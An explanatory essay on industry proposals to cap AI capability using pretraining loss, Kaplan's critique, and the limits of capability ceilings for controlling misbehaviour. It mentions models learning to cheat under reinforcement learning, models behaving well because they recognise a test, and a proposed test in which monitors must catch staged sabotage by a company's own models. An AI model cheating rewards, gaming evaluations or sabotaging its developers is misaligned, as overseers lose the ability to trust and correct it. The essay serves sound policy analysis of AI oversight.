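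In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

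A perplexity of 2 means that a model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. Under Pachocki's plan, a company would not cross the first limit until its ability to monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

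One strength of the proposal is that loss is a single number that a company can measure long before a product is ready. It also helps predict how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. Since the measurement only involves predicting text, a model probably has less opportunity to behave well just because it recognizes a test.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed serious drawbacks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results. A limit on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equal. The Rupture Brief reported that the two models have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

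Kaplan also argued that if companies limited only the first stage of training, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. This concern is reasonable, because rewarding a model for results can teach it to cheat. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.76 at Anthropic. An outside body could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text, but the test would still miss what a model learned during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's two essays name no outside body to check the scores, whereas Kaplan's reply discusses placing independent evaluators inside companies.

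Even if capability could be measured perfectly, a ceiling on it would not limit misbehavior, because equally capable models can misbehave at very different rates. More capable models often make fewer mistakes, so the ceiling might exclude a model that is more reliable than one it allows. The ceiling would also be the same for a model that 200 officers use and one that three million people use.

A ceiling restricts how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved, but doesn't show how often it would misbehave. A ceiling is still worth having for loss of control, where nobody can measure that rate. OpenAI's plan could also include a limit on misbehavior in its monitoring milestone. For example, the milestone could require a company's monitors to catch at least 99% of sabotage by its own models. To show this with 95% confidence, testers could stage 299 realistic acts of sabotage, and the monitors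 would have to catch every one.
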